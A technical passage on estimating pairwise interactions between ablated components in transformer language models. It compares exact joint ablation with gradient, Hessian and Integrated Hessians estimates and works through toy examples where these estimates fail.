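Subtracting a fixed vector from B's output loses the dependence term, because the same vector is subtracted whether or not A has changed that output. In the chain with a = 2, w = 3 and v = 1, B's normal output is 6. The table compares subtraction with two replacements of B's output, with A zero-ablated throughout.

| What happens to B | Intact | A ablated | B changed | Both | I |
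|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output replaced with 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Output replaced with 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| 6 subtracted from output | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 |

Replacing B's output with 0 and subtracting 6 from it have the same effect in the intact network. Once A is ablated, however, subtracting 6 changes B's output to −6 instead of 0. An interaction of zero is therefore correct for subtraction but not for ablation. A second derivative with respect to the activations has the same limitation, because a small change to B's output also adds a fixed vector.

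The middle row shows that the limit based on step lengths does not carry over to different layers. Replacing B's output with its own normal value is a step of length zero and has no effect alone. But it also fixes B's output, which cuts A's only route to the score, so the interaction is still −6. In the residual stream, the four values no longer form a parallelogram, because B writes something different when only A is ablated. INT avoids this problem because it always inserts one of two recorded outputs.

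If the gate derivative Yₛₜ never exceeds some limit in absolute value, neither does its average. Lin and colleagues prove a version of this for any set of units to be pruned, whichever layers they are in. The limit for each pair holds regardless of which other units in the set have already been removed. Their pruning method doesn't estimate the constants, so the result shows what keeps interactions small but doesn't give a numerical limit.

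### Why compiled transformers show so little

INT was practically zero throughout 99 of the 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain by how the compiler, Tracr, builds them. Tracr gives each program variable its own directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to those of the other variables, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Changing one unit's output therefore affects only the operations that use it. INT can be nonzero only if one of those operations also uses something else that differs between the two inputs, for example when it compares two counts. Even in the other 30 networks, INT was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the unit changed the output.

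The effects of two ablations need not add up in these networks, even if every INT is zero. In the chain Y = vb with b = wa, INT is zero for both units because neither unit's effect depends on anything that bypasses it, but the pairwise interaction is −vwa. A compiled program that computes its answer in several steps contains such chains, so summing the separate effects of ablating two successive steps can count the same contribution twice.

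### Ablation by editing weights

Two recent papers apply the same calculus to ablations that change a network's weights. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, starts from an attention head that computes a vector x and writes Wx into the stream, where W is its output matrix. Removing a direction u of unit length from the inputs of W deletes exactly one term from what the head writes:

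(Wu) × (u · x)

The direction Wu is fixed, but the amount u · x depends on what the head computes in the current run. A weight edit is therefore a kind of replacement, and earlier ablations change how much the edit removes.

Khemais works out one dependent pair, an attention head and the MLP of its own layer. The MLP's input r already includes the head's output. If an edit removes η from the head's output, and g stands for the MLP together with its normalisation, the MLP's output changes by

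g(r − η) − g(r) = −(derivative of g at r) × η − R

where the remainder R is at most a constant times |η|². This change exists whether or not anyone ablates the MLP. Khemais calls the resulting error in a fully additive model the interaction, which is not quite I(A,B). The two are easy to relate if the layer is the last one, the score is a linear function of the stream, and the second ablation sets the whole MLP output to zero. Then I is simply the effect of this change on the score. Its leading term is proportional to the head's step alone, so halving that step roughly halves the interaction, where two units in the same position of the stream would need to shrink together to reduce it to a quarter.

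Khemais compared the additive model with real edits in five small transformers trained on an artificial task. Over 39 combinations of ablated units, the additive model's predictions were worse where the interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 combinations seemed to show a clean threshold between good and bad predictions, but it disappeared when Khemais added the other 25.

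*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* extends the analysis to units any number of layers apart. It gives each of two edited layers a gate and recomputes what the later edit removes as the earlier gate changes. The result is the double integral derived above, with the opposite sign because the paper uses the second difference. On the same small transformers, it splits the additive model's error into a part from editing each layer alone and a part that appears only when several layers are edited together. The median sizes of these parts were 0.31 and 0.59 logits over 1,440 measurements, but the median total was 0.30 because the two parts often cancelled.

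The paper does not reach a usable limit for distant units. That would require limiting how much a change can grow through all the layers in between, and the paper does this only for a single attention head and a change at a single earlier token. Such a change can affect the head's output by altering the information the head copies from the token or how much attention the token receives. Both effects are proportional to the head's existing attention to that token. In checks at 12 places in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers, the single-head limit always held but was 12 to 111 times too high. A version computed from the weights alone was typically 170,000 times too high, and chaining several layers would multiply these errors.

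The paper also reports measurements of three real head-MLP pairs in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the indirect object task. A search over heads and MLP layers produced a small circuit for each of five pairs of names, and three of these circuits contained both a head and an MLP. In each of the three, the first head and the first MLP the search found were zero-ablated, separately and together.

| Names | Earlier unit | Later unit | Absolute interaction ÷ sum of the absolute single effects |
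|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | MLP, layer 22 or 23 | Head, layer 25 | 0.124 |
| Alice and Bob | MLP, layer 22 or 23 | Head, layer 25 | 0.327 |
| Sarah and Tom | Head, layer 19 | MLP, layer 22 | 0.066 |

Three pairs, each measured with one pair of names, are weak evidence about heads and MLPs in general. They show that an interaction between layers can range from minor to a third of the single effects in the same model on the same task. The paper also looked for a rule to predict the interaction's sign. In two cases the interaction has the same sign as the sum of the single effects, but for Sarah and Tom it is −0.117 although both single effects are positive. The gate derivative gives a reason to doubt that any simple rule exists. Its sign depends on how the earlier unit's change reaches the later unit and how the later unit responds, and the two single effects contain information about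 neither.

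## Estimating the interaction from gradients

Joint ablation requires a separate run for each pair of units. A backward pass computes a derivative for every unit at once, so gradients can estimate many interactions from one pass. The exact interaction is minus the average of the mixed derivative Yₛₜ over the gate square, and gradient estimates differ in how much of the square they cover.

### The mixed derivative at the intact network

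The most local estimate uses only the corner of the square where both units are intact:

I(A,B) ≈ −Yₛₜ(0,0)

This is exact if the mixed derivative is constant over the square. To compute it for every pair of heads in GPT-2 small, give each of the 144 heads its own gate and proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on the replacement prompt and store every head's output. (Mean ablation uses stored averages instead, and zero ablation skips this step.)
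2. Run the original prompt with every gate at 0 and compute the score.
3. Run a backward pass to get the derivative of the score with respect to all 144 gates. Keep the record of this calculation, so that the next step can differentiate it.
4. Take the entry for head A and differentiate it with respect to all 144 gates. The result is A's row of the Hessian, which has one diagonal entry and 143 mixed ones.
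5. Flip the signs of the mixed entries, then repeat step 4 for the next head.

Step 3 already includes attribution patching. The derivative with respect to a gate is the gradient multiplied by the step towards the replacement, and its negative is the estimated ablation effect.

In the toy network Y = 3a + 2b + 5ab, with both outputs at 1 and zero ablation, the derivative of Y with respect to A's gate is −3 − 5(1 − t), where t is B's gate. At t = 0 this derivative is −8, so attribution patching gives A an effect of 8. Differentiating the expression with respect to t gives 5. Effects are measured as drops in Y, so the estimated interaction is −5. The four runs give the same interaction, with scores of 10 when neither component is ablated, 2 when A is ablated, 3 when B is ablated and 0 when both are.

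The mixed derivative can detect a dormant backup that the gradient misses. In Y = a + b − ab, the derivative with respect to B's gate is 0 in the intact network, as it would be for an irrelevant unit. The mixed derivative is −1, because B starts to matter as soon as A's output falls. The proof by Gong and colleagues covers only measurements of one unit at a time, so this doesn't contradict it. But the mixed derivative in the intact network would also miss a backup that responds only after A has lost most of its output.

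Step 4 is a Hessian-vector product, where the vector is 1 for A's gate and 0 for all the others. The software computes it without building the whole Hessian. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, use such products to correct single ablation effects, and cite Pearlmutter (1994) for the technique. They put the compute at about three times that of a backward pass. On GPT-2 small they measured 1.1 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.4 for attribution patching.

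### Practical obstacles to second derivatives

The fast attention code in common software packages often cannot be differentiated twice. *The Standardization Trap* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, ran into this with fused attention kernels, which carry out several steps of attention in one operation. It had to compute its Hessians with a plainer implementation, one column at a time. To check that the two implementations agreed, it compared the Hessian-vector products with finite differences of the gradient from the fast version:

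(Hessian × direction) ≈ [gradient after a small step forward − gradient after a small step back] ÷ (total distance between the two points)

The same check works for gates. The Hessian is symmetric, which allows another check with no extra computation. The entry for B in A's row should equal the entry for A in B's row, apart from rounding error.

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives with respect to their inputs are zero wherever they exist (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021, *Explaining Explanations*). For two units in the same layer followed only by linear layers and ReLUs, this estimate is zero whatever the true interaction is. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) suggests studying a version of the network with softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, which has usable second derivatives but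 is a slightly different network.

### Why one product per unit is enough

The number of off-diagonal terms grows with the square of the number of units, but one Hessian-vector product returns a whole row of them. Measuring them all therefore takes one product per unit, whereas Zhang and Wang state that the number of products also grows with the square.

This is true even when each unit outputs a vector. Let δ_A be the change in A's output when it is ablated. Build one long vector that has δ_A in A's positions and zeros in every other unit's positions, and multiply the Hessian by it. In B's positions, the result is H_BA δ_A, where H_BA is the block of second derivatives linking the two units. The dot product of this with δ_B gives the term for the pair:

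δ_Bᵀ H_BA δ_A

The same product contains the corresponding block for every other unit. For 144 heads, that means 144 products followed by thousands of dot products, which cost almost nothing. A quadratic number of products would be necessary only if each one returned the second derivatives for a single unit B. (With activations instead of gates, the result still lacks the dependence term for units in different layers.)

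One product is too few to correct all the heads, however. In an appendix, Zhang and Wang describe computing every head's correction with one product, by changing all the heads at once and reading off each head's part of the result. In general, A's part is the sum of its entire row, which is its diagonal entry plus its mixed terms with all the other heads. In Y = ab, the diagonal entries are 0 and the mixed entry is 1. Attribution patching already gives the correct effect of 1 for each unit, but a correction of half the row sum would wrongly change it to 1/2. Getting the diagonal entry alone takes more products, or an assumption that the mixed terms in each row cancel.

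If the direction vector is 1 for the gates of the three name movers and 0 elsewhere, one Hessian-vector product gives, for each other head, the sum of its mixed derivatives with those three.

### Comparing gradients with A intact and ablated

A second approach runs attribution patching twice, once in the intact network and once with A ablated. Writing Ê for an attribution-patching estimate, the interaction is approximately

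I(A,B) ≈ Ê(B given A) − Ê(B)

The gradient method replaces the two effects of B in the exact formula with gradient estimates. Each backward pass estimates the effect of every possible B, so ablating A once gives estimates for all pairs that include A. For 144 heads, the whole table takes 145 forward passes and 145 backward passes, one of each for the intact network and for each ablated head.

In gate notation, the estimate is

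−[Yₜ(1,0) − Yₜ(0,0)] = −∫₀¹ Yₛₜ(s,0) ds

This estimate averages the mixed derivative along one edge of the square, where A's gate moves from 0 to 1 and B's gate stays at 0, so it takes full account of A's ablation but treats B's as a small change. One can also see it as the finite difference of the gradient from the previous check, with a single step from A intact to A ablated.

The estimate depends on which unit we ablate. Suppose Y = a²b, the outputs a and b are both 1, and ablation sets them to 0, so the exact interaction is −1. Ablating A and differentiating with respect to B's gate gives −1, because Y is linear in b. Ablating B and differentiating with respect to A's gate gives −2. The 145 passes produce both estimates for every pair, so comparing them requires no extra passes. A large disagreement means that at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, since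 both can be wrong by the same amount.

The gradient in the run with A ablated must be multiplied by the distance from B's output in that run to its replacement. If B is in a later layer than A, this distance may differ from the one in the intact run. For example, in a chain where A outputs 2, B triples that output and the score is B's output, B outputs 6 in the intact network and 0 when A is zero-ablated. Ê(B) is therefore 6, Ê(B given A) is 0 and the interaction is −6, which is correct. Reusing the stored output of 6 would give an estimate of 6 in both runs and an interaction of zero. A gate on B avoids this mistake automatically.

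Unlike the second derivative at the intact network, this method needs only first derivatives, so it works with fast attention code and can detect changes of slope in ReLU networks. Because it ablates each head, its forward runs also give the exact effect of each ablation on its own.

Janizek and colleagues cite two earlier methods that applied similar ideas to input features. Greenside and colleagues, working in genomics, measured how one feature's attribution changes when another feature's value changes. Cui and colleagues looked for pairs of features with large second derivatives in Bayesian neural networks. For attention heads, Gong and colleagues tested a two-state version of attribution patching as a way to find backups.

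### Averaging over a grid

The most complete gradient estimate samples the whole square. Divide it into k × k equal cells, set the two gates to the values at the centre of each cell, compute the mixed derivative there, and average:

I(A,B) ≈ −(1/k²) × (sum of Yₛₜ over the k² centres)

As the grid becomes finer, this estimate approaches the exact interaction for any smooth score. The estimates differ for the network Y = a²b², whose mixed derivative, 4(1 − s)(1 − t), is largest at the intact corner.

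| Method | Estimated I(A,B) for Y = a²b² |
|---|---|
| Mixed derivative at the intact network | −4 |
| Gradients with A intact and ablated | −2 |
| Grid with a single point at the centre | −1 |
| Exact value from four runs | −1 |

One central point is enough here because the mixed derivative is linear in each gate. A real network will usually need more points.

Even a small grid takes more computation than the four forward runs that give the exact interaction. Each point needs a forward pass and two backward passes, and each pair needs its own grid because the points inside the square have both gates partly closed. A grid can still show where in the square the mixed derivative is large, which can explain why an estimate that used less computation went wrong.

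Only B's gate needs to be sampled, because the average of Yₛₜ over A's gate is exactly the difference between two gradients with respect to B's gate, one with A ablated and one with A intact. With k values of B's gate, 2k first-order gradients therefore replace k² second derivatives. Applying the same step to B's gate removes the gradients too, and the interaction can be computed from the four runs alone.

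### How the costs compare

These figures give the compute needed to cover all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small on one prompt, excluding the single run that collects the replacement outputs.

| Method | Passes through the network |
|---|---|
| Exact joint ablation | 10,441 forward |
| Mixed derivative at the intact network | 1 forward, 1 backward and 144 second-order backward |
| Gradients with each head intact and ablated | 145 forward and 145 backward |
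| Grid of 3 × 3 points | 92,664 forward, each with two backward passes |

A backward pass typically takes about as much compute as two forward passes, and a second-order one takes more, so the two-state method probably needs the least compute for a complete table. Examining only the pairs that include one particular head takes just one Hessian-vector product or, with the two-state method, one extra ablation.

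Gradient estimates hardly seem worthwhile for the heads of a small model. Gong and colleagues took 2.9 seconds on one GPU to ablate all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on 48 prompts. At that speed, ablating all 10,296 pairs of heads would take about three and a half minutes.

The saving matters more with more units, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the same set of single ablations took 180 seconds. All 523,776 joint ablations would take about 26 hours, whereas the two-state gradient would take around 9 minutes if each backward pass takes as long as two forward passes. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, which form about 679 million pairs. At the speed measured for its heads, ablating every pair would take over five months, and the two-state gradient would take less than an hour.

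### Diagonal and mixed terms

Second-order methods for attribution patching often correct single effects rather than measuring interactions. To see the difference, expand the score around the intact network, with all derivatives taken at s = t = 0:

Y(s,t) ≈ Y(0,0) + sYₛ + tYₜ + ½s²Yₛₛ + ½t²Yₜₜ + stYₛₜ

Ablating A alone means setting s = 1 and t = 0, which gives

E(A) ≈ −Yₛ − ½Yₛₛ

The first term is the attribution-patching estimate. The second is a correction for how the score curves along A's own change. Ablating both units gives

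E(A and B) ≈ −Yₛ − ½Yₛₛ − Yₜ − ½Yₜₜ − Yₛₜ

Subtracting the two single effects from the joint effect leaves only −Yₛₜ. The mixed term has no factor of ½ because it appears twice in the Hessian, once in A's row and once in B's.

Deng and colleagues make the same split for input features, separating the Hessian into an "independent" matrix, which contains only the diagonal, and an "interactive" matrix, which contains the rest. Each diagonal term belongs to a single feature, but each mixed term belongs to a pair, so an attribution method needs a rule for dividing it between the two features.

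Zhang and Wang's correction is the diagonal term. For a unit whose output changes by the vector δ, the correction is ½δᵀHδ, with H restricted to that unit's own coordinates. For a head, this H has off-diagonal entries because the head's output has many coordinates. These entries describe how parts of that one head's output combine, so they all contribute to the single diagonal entry for the head's gate.

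The toy network Y = 3a² + 2b + 5ab has both a squared term and a cross term. Attribution patching estimates the effect of ablating A as 11, but the true effect is 8. The second derivative with respect to A's gate is 6, and subtracting half of that from 11 gives 8. The mixed derivative is 5, so the interaction is −5, and this correction doesn't change it. If 3a² were replaced by 3a, the correction would be zero and the interaction would still be −5.

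Correcting the estimated effects of single ablations can make them more accurate without providing any more information about pairs. Zhang and Wang prove an upper bound on the total error when their method corrects only the units it flags as unreliable. But the bound applies to the sum of effects from separate ablations, and they note that joint changes add off-diagonal terms.

### What adding up scores leaves out

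Researchers often score units separately and add the scores to estimate the effect of ablating the whole set. This assumes that the interactions are zero, or at least that they and the errors in the scores cancel. If the sum is correct for A alone, for B alone and for both together, then E(A and B) = E(A) + E(B), so I(A,B) = 0. If it is correct for every possible set, every pairwise interaction is zero.

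Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the joint effect of a set of any size as the sum of the single effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more units. Even perfect measurements of the single effects would leave out all of these cross-interactions. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* likewise cautions that its own method's accurate estimates of separate effects do not imply a faithful circuit when the units change together.

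A method can rely on the same assumption without explicitly adding effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scores each connection, ranks the connections by absolute score and keeps the top k as a circuit. This is a reasonable search method, but the ranking does not account for how one connection's importance depends on which others are kept.

That paper also warns against using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the score for attribution patching. KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the intact network's. It is zero in the intact network and never negative, so the intact network is at a minimum and every first derivative there is zero.

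The mixed derivative is generally not zero there, but it can be misleading. Say that two small ablations shift the logits by v and w, and that these shifts add exactly. The KL divergence after both is then approximately

½(v + w)ᵀF(v + w) = ½vᵀFv + ½wᵀFw + vᵀFw

where F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in the logits. The last term is an interaction in KL divergence. It is positive when the two ablations push the probabilities in similar directions, even though their effects on the logits don't interact at all.

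### Cross terms in pruning

Pruning researchers had to choose whether to keep the mixed terms long before attribution patching. *Optimal Brain Damage*, by LeCun, Denker and Solla (1990), estimated how much deleting a weight would raise the training error. At the end of training the first derivatives are close to zero, so the main term comes from the second derivatives. To keep the calculation manageable, the method used only the diagonal of the Hessian. *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, by Hassibi and Stork a few years later, kept the off-diagonal entries and used them to adjust the remaining weights after each deletion.

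Suppose two weights both equal 1, their diagonal second derivatives are also 1, and their mixed derivative is −0.9. Deleting either weight alone raises the error by 0.5. The diagonal approximation predicts an increase of 1 for deleting both, but the full expression gives

0.5 + 0.5 − 0.9 = 0.1

Suppose the loss is quadratic with its minimum at the trained weights, two weights both equal 1, and the second derivative with respect to each is 1. Setting either weight to zero raises the loss by 0.5. If the mixed derivative is −0.9, removing both raises it by only 0.1, because the effects of the two removals largely offset each other. If the mixed derivative is +0.9, removing both raises it by 1.9. The diagonal of the Hessian is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The interaction I, which is the joint increase minus the sum of the two single increases, is −0.9 in the first case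 and +0.9 in the second. It has the same sign as the mixed derivative here because the two weights have the same sign.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues developed Integrated Hessians to explain how pairs of input features contribute to a network's prediction. The method builds on integrated gradients, which follow a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and add up each feature's slope along the way. Each feature's attribution is itself a function of the input, so one can apply integrated gradients to it again. For two different features i and j, this gives

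Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ fᵢⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

where f is the network's output and fᵢⱼ is its mixed second derivative. The method also gives each feature a self-term, Γᵢᵢ. All the terms together add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property the paper calls interaction completeness.

One of their examples is the sentence "this movie was not bad". A pretrained transformer classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and Integrated Hessians gave "not" and "bad" a positive interaction, as one would hope. A smaller convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and most of the interactions it had learned were negative.

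To apply the formula to units, let x contain their intact outputs and x′ their replacements. For Y = ab, with both outputs at 1 and replacements of 0, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere. The average of αβ over the two integrals is 1/4, so Γ_AB and Γ_BA are both 1/4:

| Term | Integrated Hessians | Changes measured from the ablated state |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1/4 | 0 |
| B alone | 1/4 | 0 |
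| Pair | 1/2 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1 |

The right-hand column starts with both units ablated. Restoring either one alone changes nothing, and restoring both raises the score by 1, so the whole change is due to their interaction. The second difference has size 1, and I(A,B) is −1 in the damage convention. Integrated Hessians assigns the pair an interaction of only half that size.

The two columns divide the same total differently because Integrated Hessians moves both outputs along a straight line from (0,0) to (1,1). B is partly active while A is rising, so the score has a slope with respect to a, and the method assigns part of that slope to A alone. Four-run measurement also uses the corners where one unit is intact and the other is ablated, which the line never reaches.

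Even when doubled, the pair's share can differ from the second difference. For Y = a²b, the doubled share is 4/9, but the second difference is 1. For Y = 9a²b − 8ab, the second difference is also 1, but the doubled share is 0 because the contributions of the two products cancel. Integrated Hessians can therefore assign zero interaction to two units that interact under joint ablation.

Other units also affect the result, because the line moves all of them together. If Y = abc and all three outputs are 1, ablating A and B separately and together while C stays intact gives a second difference of 1. Integrated Hessians assigns 2/9 to each of the three pairs and 1/9 to each unit by itself, which again adds up to 1. It thus spreads a three-way interaction over pairs and single units. This divides the prediction consistently, but the share for A and B no longer describes the effect of ablating only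 those two.

Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) show in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* that the terms in each row sum to that feature's ordinary integrated gradient, and that all pair terms vanish when the model is additive. They fitted a model to 500 samples from a function with known interactions, and the second-order attributions recovered the right structure. The method can therefore be good at finding which features interact, even though its values don't estimate I(A,B).

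All pairs share the same line, so one Hessian-vector product at each point gives a whole row of the interaction table. With 10 points for each of the two integrals, a full table for 144 heads would take 14,400 products, more than the number of forward runs needed for exact joint ablation. However, the path depends only on the product αβ, so the double integral reduces to a weighted single integral. With 10 points, the full table would then take 1,440 products.

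The choice of evaluation points also affects the estimate. Janizek and colleagues approximate each integral with a sum, using the right-hand end of each interval. For Y = ab with 10 points in each direction, this gives Γ_AB = 0.3025, which is 21% above the exact value of 0.25. With 100 points in each direction, it gives about 0.255. Midpoints give exactly 0.25, even with one point in each direction.

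## When gradient estimates are accurate and when they fail

The simplest gradient estimate takes the mixed derivative at the intact network and assumes that it is the same over the whole gate square. This is correct for any score of the form

Y(s,t) = f(s) + g(t) + kst

because the mixed derivative is then k everywhere. The functions f and g can have any shape, since they affect only the single effects. If both are straight lines, Y is bilinear in the two gates and attribution patching gives the right single effects too. Y = ab and Y = a + b − ab are both bilinear. The two-state gradient, which runs attribution patching once with A intact and once with A ablated, needs only that Y be linear in B's gate.

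Attention comes close to this form when one unit changes how much attention a token receives and the other changes the information stored at that token, because the head multiplies the two. But softmax, normalisation and the MLPs add curvature that varies with the activations.

The estimate is also close when the ablations are small. For two heads in the same layer, the exact interaction depends on the average Hessian over a parallelogram in the residual stream, and the local estimate uses the Hessian at one corner. Suppose the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance. The error is then at most

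½ × L × |Δa| × |Δb| × (|Δa| + |Δb|)

where |Δa| and |Δb| are the lengths of the two steps. Halving both steps cuts the interaction to about a quarter but this limit to an eighth, so the worst-case relative error halves.

Zhang and Wang made the same assumption about single units and estimated the constant for the heads of GPT-2. Its median fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, probably because late heads have fewer layers after them. These estimates are lower bounds, since they probed only one direction per head. The error exceeded the limit based on them for 18% of head-prompt pairs, mostly in the first layer. Still, the drop across layers suggests that local estimates are safer for late heads than for early ones.

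### Kinks

Take a single neuron with a ReLU activation, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

Y = max(0, a + b − 1)

With a = b = 1 and zero ablation, the four runs give the same scores as Y = ab, so I = −1. But near the intact activations Y equals a + b − 1, whose mixed derivative is 0, so the local estimate is 0.

The whole interaction comes from the line s + t = 1 in the gate square, where the slope jumps. The mixed derivative is zero on both sides of this line, and automatic differentiation also returns zero on the line itself, so averaging over a finer grid still gives zero.

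The two-state gradient can detect the jump only if ablating A moves the neuron across the kink. With a threshold of 1.1 instead of 1, the exact interaction is −0.9 and the two-state gradient gives −1. With a threshold of 0.9, the exact interaction is again −0.9, but the neuron stays active after A is ablated, so the slope doesn't change and the estimate is 0.

This dependence on one threshold matters less when the output combines many neurons with different thresholds. Suppose Y is the average of many ReLU neurons, each computing max(0, a + b − c), with thresholds c spread evenly between 0 and 2. Y is then very close to (a + b)²/4, a smooth curve with a mixed derivative of ½. The exact interaction is −0.5, and the two-state estimate matches it because about half of the neurons switch off when A is ablated. The Hessian computed by software is still zero, because it sums the second derivatives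 of the individual neurons, which are all zero. The two-state gradient is therefore the better choice for ReLU networks.

The alternative is to smooth the activation function. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with SoftPlus before computing Integrated Hessians:

SoftPlus(x) = log(1 + e^(βx)) / β

This function rounds off the corner, and a larger β keeps it closer to ReLU. The network needs no retraining, and they cite a proof by Dombrowski and colleagues that the substitution barely changes a trained network's outputs and first-order attributions. Second-order estimates are more sensitive to β, as the single neuron shows:

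| β | Exact I after smoothing | Mixed derivative at the intact network | Grid of 10 × 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.24 |
| 10 | −0.86 | −0.0005 | −0.87 |
| 100 | −0.99 | 0 | −2.50 |

With β = 1, all three values agree, but the smoothed network no longer behaves like the original, whose interaction is −1. With β = 100, the smoothed network behaves like the original, but its curvature lies in a band too narrow for the grid to sample well. Setting β = 10 works for the grid but not for the local estimate, which is no stronger than −0.22 at any β.

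Janizek and colleagues prove a related bound for Integrated Hessians in a one-layer network: the number of points needed for a given accuracy grows at most with the square of β. In practice, they found that fewer than 300 points were enough, and about 50 often sufficed. GPT-2 and Llama avoid the problem of zero second derivatives because their activation functions are smooth, though these functions still bend sharply near zero.

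### Flat regions

Y = min(1, a + b) has the same four scores as Y = a + b − ab, so I = +1. In the intact network a + b is 2, and the score stops rising at 1, so every derivative is zero. Attribution patching correctly estimates each unit's effect as 0, but the mixed derivative wrongly estimates their interaction as 0 instead of +1.

B has no influence here until A is completely ablated, unlike the backup in Y = a + b − ab, so no measurement taken only near the intact network can distinguish B from a unit that does nothing.

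The two-state gradient is also sensitive to small changes in the units' outputs here. With A ablated, a + b is exactly 1, which is where the kink is, so the estimate depends on whether B's output is slightly below or above 1. If both units output 0.9, the estimate is 0.9 and the exact interaction is 0.8. If both output 1.1, the estimate is 0 and the exact interaction is 1.

Janizek and colleagues report the same failure for two input features. Their network has a large output when exactly one feature is on and a small output when both or neither are on. The network is saturated at all four combinations, so the Hessian is zero at each. Integrated Hessians follows the path from both features off to both on. This path crosses the curved region, and the method gives each of the two cross terms a value of −5.48.

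### The wrong sign

A zero at least gives no false direction. A smooth score can be worse:

Y = sigmoid(4(a + b) − 5)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The scores are 0.953 with both units intact, 0.269 with either ablated and 0.007 with both ablated. Each single effect is 0.684, the joint effect is 0.946, and so I = −0.42. The gradient estimates give:

| Method | I(A,B) |
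|---|---|
| Four runs | −0.42 |
| Mixed derivative at the intact network | +0.65 |
| Gradients with A intact and ablated | +0.61 |
| Grid with one central point | −1.45 |
| Grid of 2 × 2 points | −0.53 |
| Grid of 3 × 3 points | −0.46 |
| Grid of 10 × 10 points | −0.42 |

In the intact network, the sigmoid is close to its upper limit. A small reduction in A moves it to a steeper part of the curve, where B matters more, so both local methods indicate that the units back each other up. Fully ablating A moves it past the steep part towards the lower limit, where removing B lowers the output only slightly. The mixed derivative has the misleading sign in only 28% of the gate square, but that part includes the intact corner.

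The two-state gradient has the same error, even though it ablates A completely. B's slope is 0.18 with A intact and 0.79 with A ablated, but B's actual effects are 0.68 and 0.26. The gradient underestimates the first effect and overestimates the second, so the estimated difference between them has the wrong sign.

Averaging the mixed second derivative over the square corrects the sign with a single point and the size with a modest grid. If the sigmoid only converts a logit into a probability, it is simpler to use the logit as the score. The logits in this example are 3, −1, −1 and −5, which are additive, so every estimate on that scale is correctly 0. Changing the score does not remove a saturating function inside the network.

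### Second-order corrections in language models

Zhang and Wang tested how much second derivatives improve attribution patching in language models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used three tasks, the indirect object task, Greater-Than and factual sentence completion, for a total of 14 combinations of model and task. The score was the log-probability of the correct next token. For each prompt, they took the five heads with the largest true effects, averaged the absolute errors of the estimates and divided by the range of the true effects.

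The one-step correction adds half of the unit's own second derivative. The multi-step version divides the unit's path into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and second derivative at the start of each. If the second derivative changes smoothly, the upper bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K².

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
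| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

One step made the estimate worse only for Pythia-410M on the indirect object task. Zhang and Wang attribute this to steps too long for a second-order expansion to hold. Five steps brought the error slightly below that of plain attribution patching.

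The factual results are harder to explain. Five steps left errors of over 60% in Pythia-410M, and integrating the gradient over ten points along each head's path left an error of 63.91%. That integral should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, so either ten points are too few for these paths, or the estimate and the measured ablation differ in some other way. More second-order steps would fix only the first problem.

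A unit's own activation function is a poor guide to where attribution patching will fail, because the curvature that matters comes mostly from the later layers. Interactions between units in the same layer also arise there. For neurons, Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the activation function with the curvature of the whole network's output. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%.

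Gradient estimates are more accurate when the gate comes after the activation function. Attribution patching had a median error of 33–35% for the inputs to neurons' activation functions, but only 4–6% for the outputs. The error is larger for inputs because the effect of a gate there passes through the activation function's curve.

Zhang and Wang also propose a warning score, the size of the second-order correction divided by the size of the first-order estimate. The score correctly flagged L4H11 in GPT-2, an early head in the indirect object circuit. The head's true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Its warning score was 1.32, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3, and the one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. In Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged 89% of the units with errors over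 50%. But it flagged 40% of all units, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

### From single effects to pairs

All of these tests concern the effects of single units, so they are not direct evidence of whether a mixed derivative predicts the interaction between two units. But they show that second derivatives can change a lot over the distance of a normal ablation, which is a reason to distrust a mixed derivative taken at one point.

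Accurate single effects are no guarantee either. Correcting both single effects in the sigmoid example works well: attribution patching gives 0.18, one step gives 0.51 and five steps give 0.70, against a true value of 0.68. The estimated interaction keeps its wrong sign, since the correction doesn't change it. Here is a more extreme case:

Y = ab − 2(1 − a)²(1 − b)²

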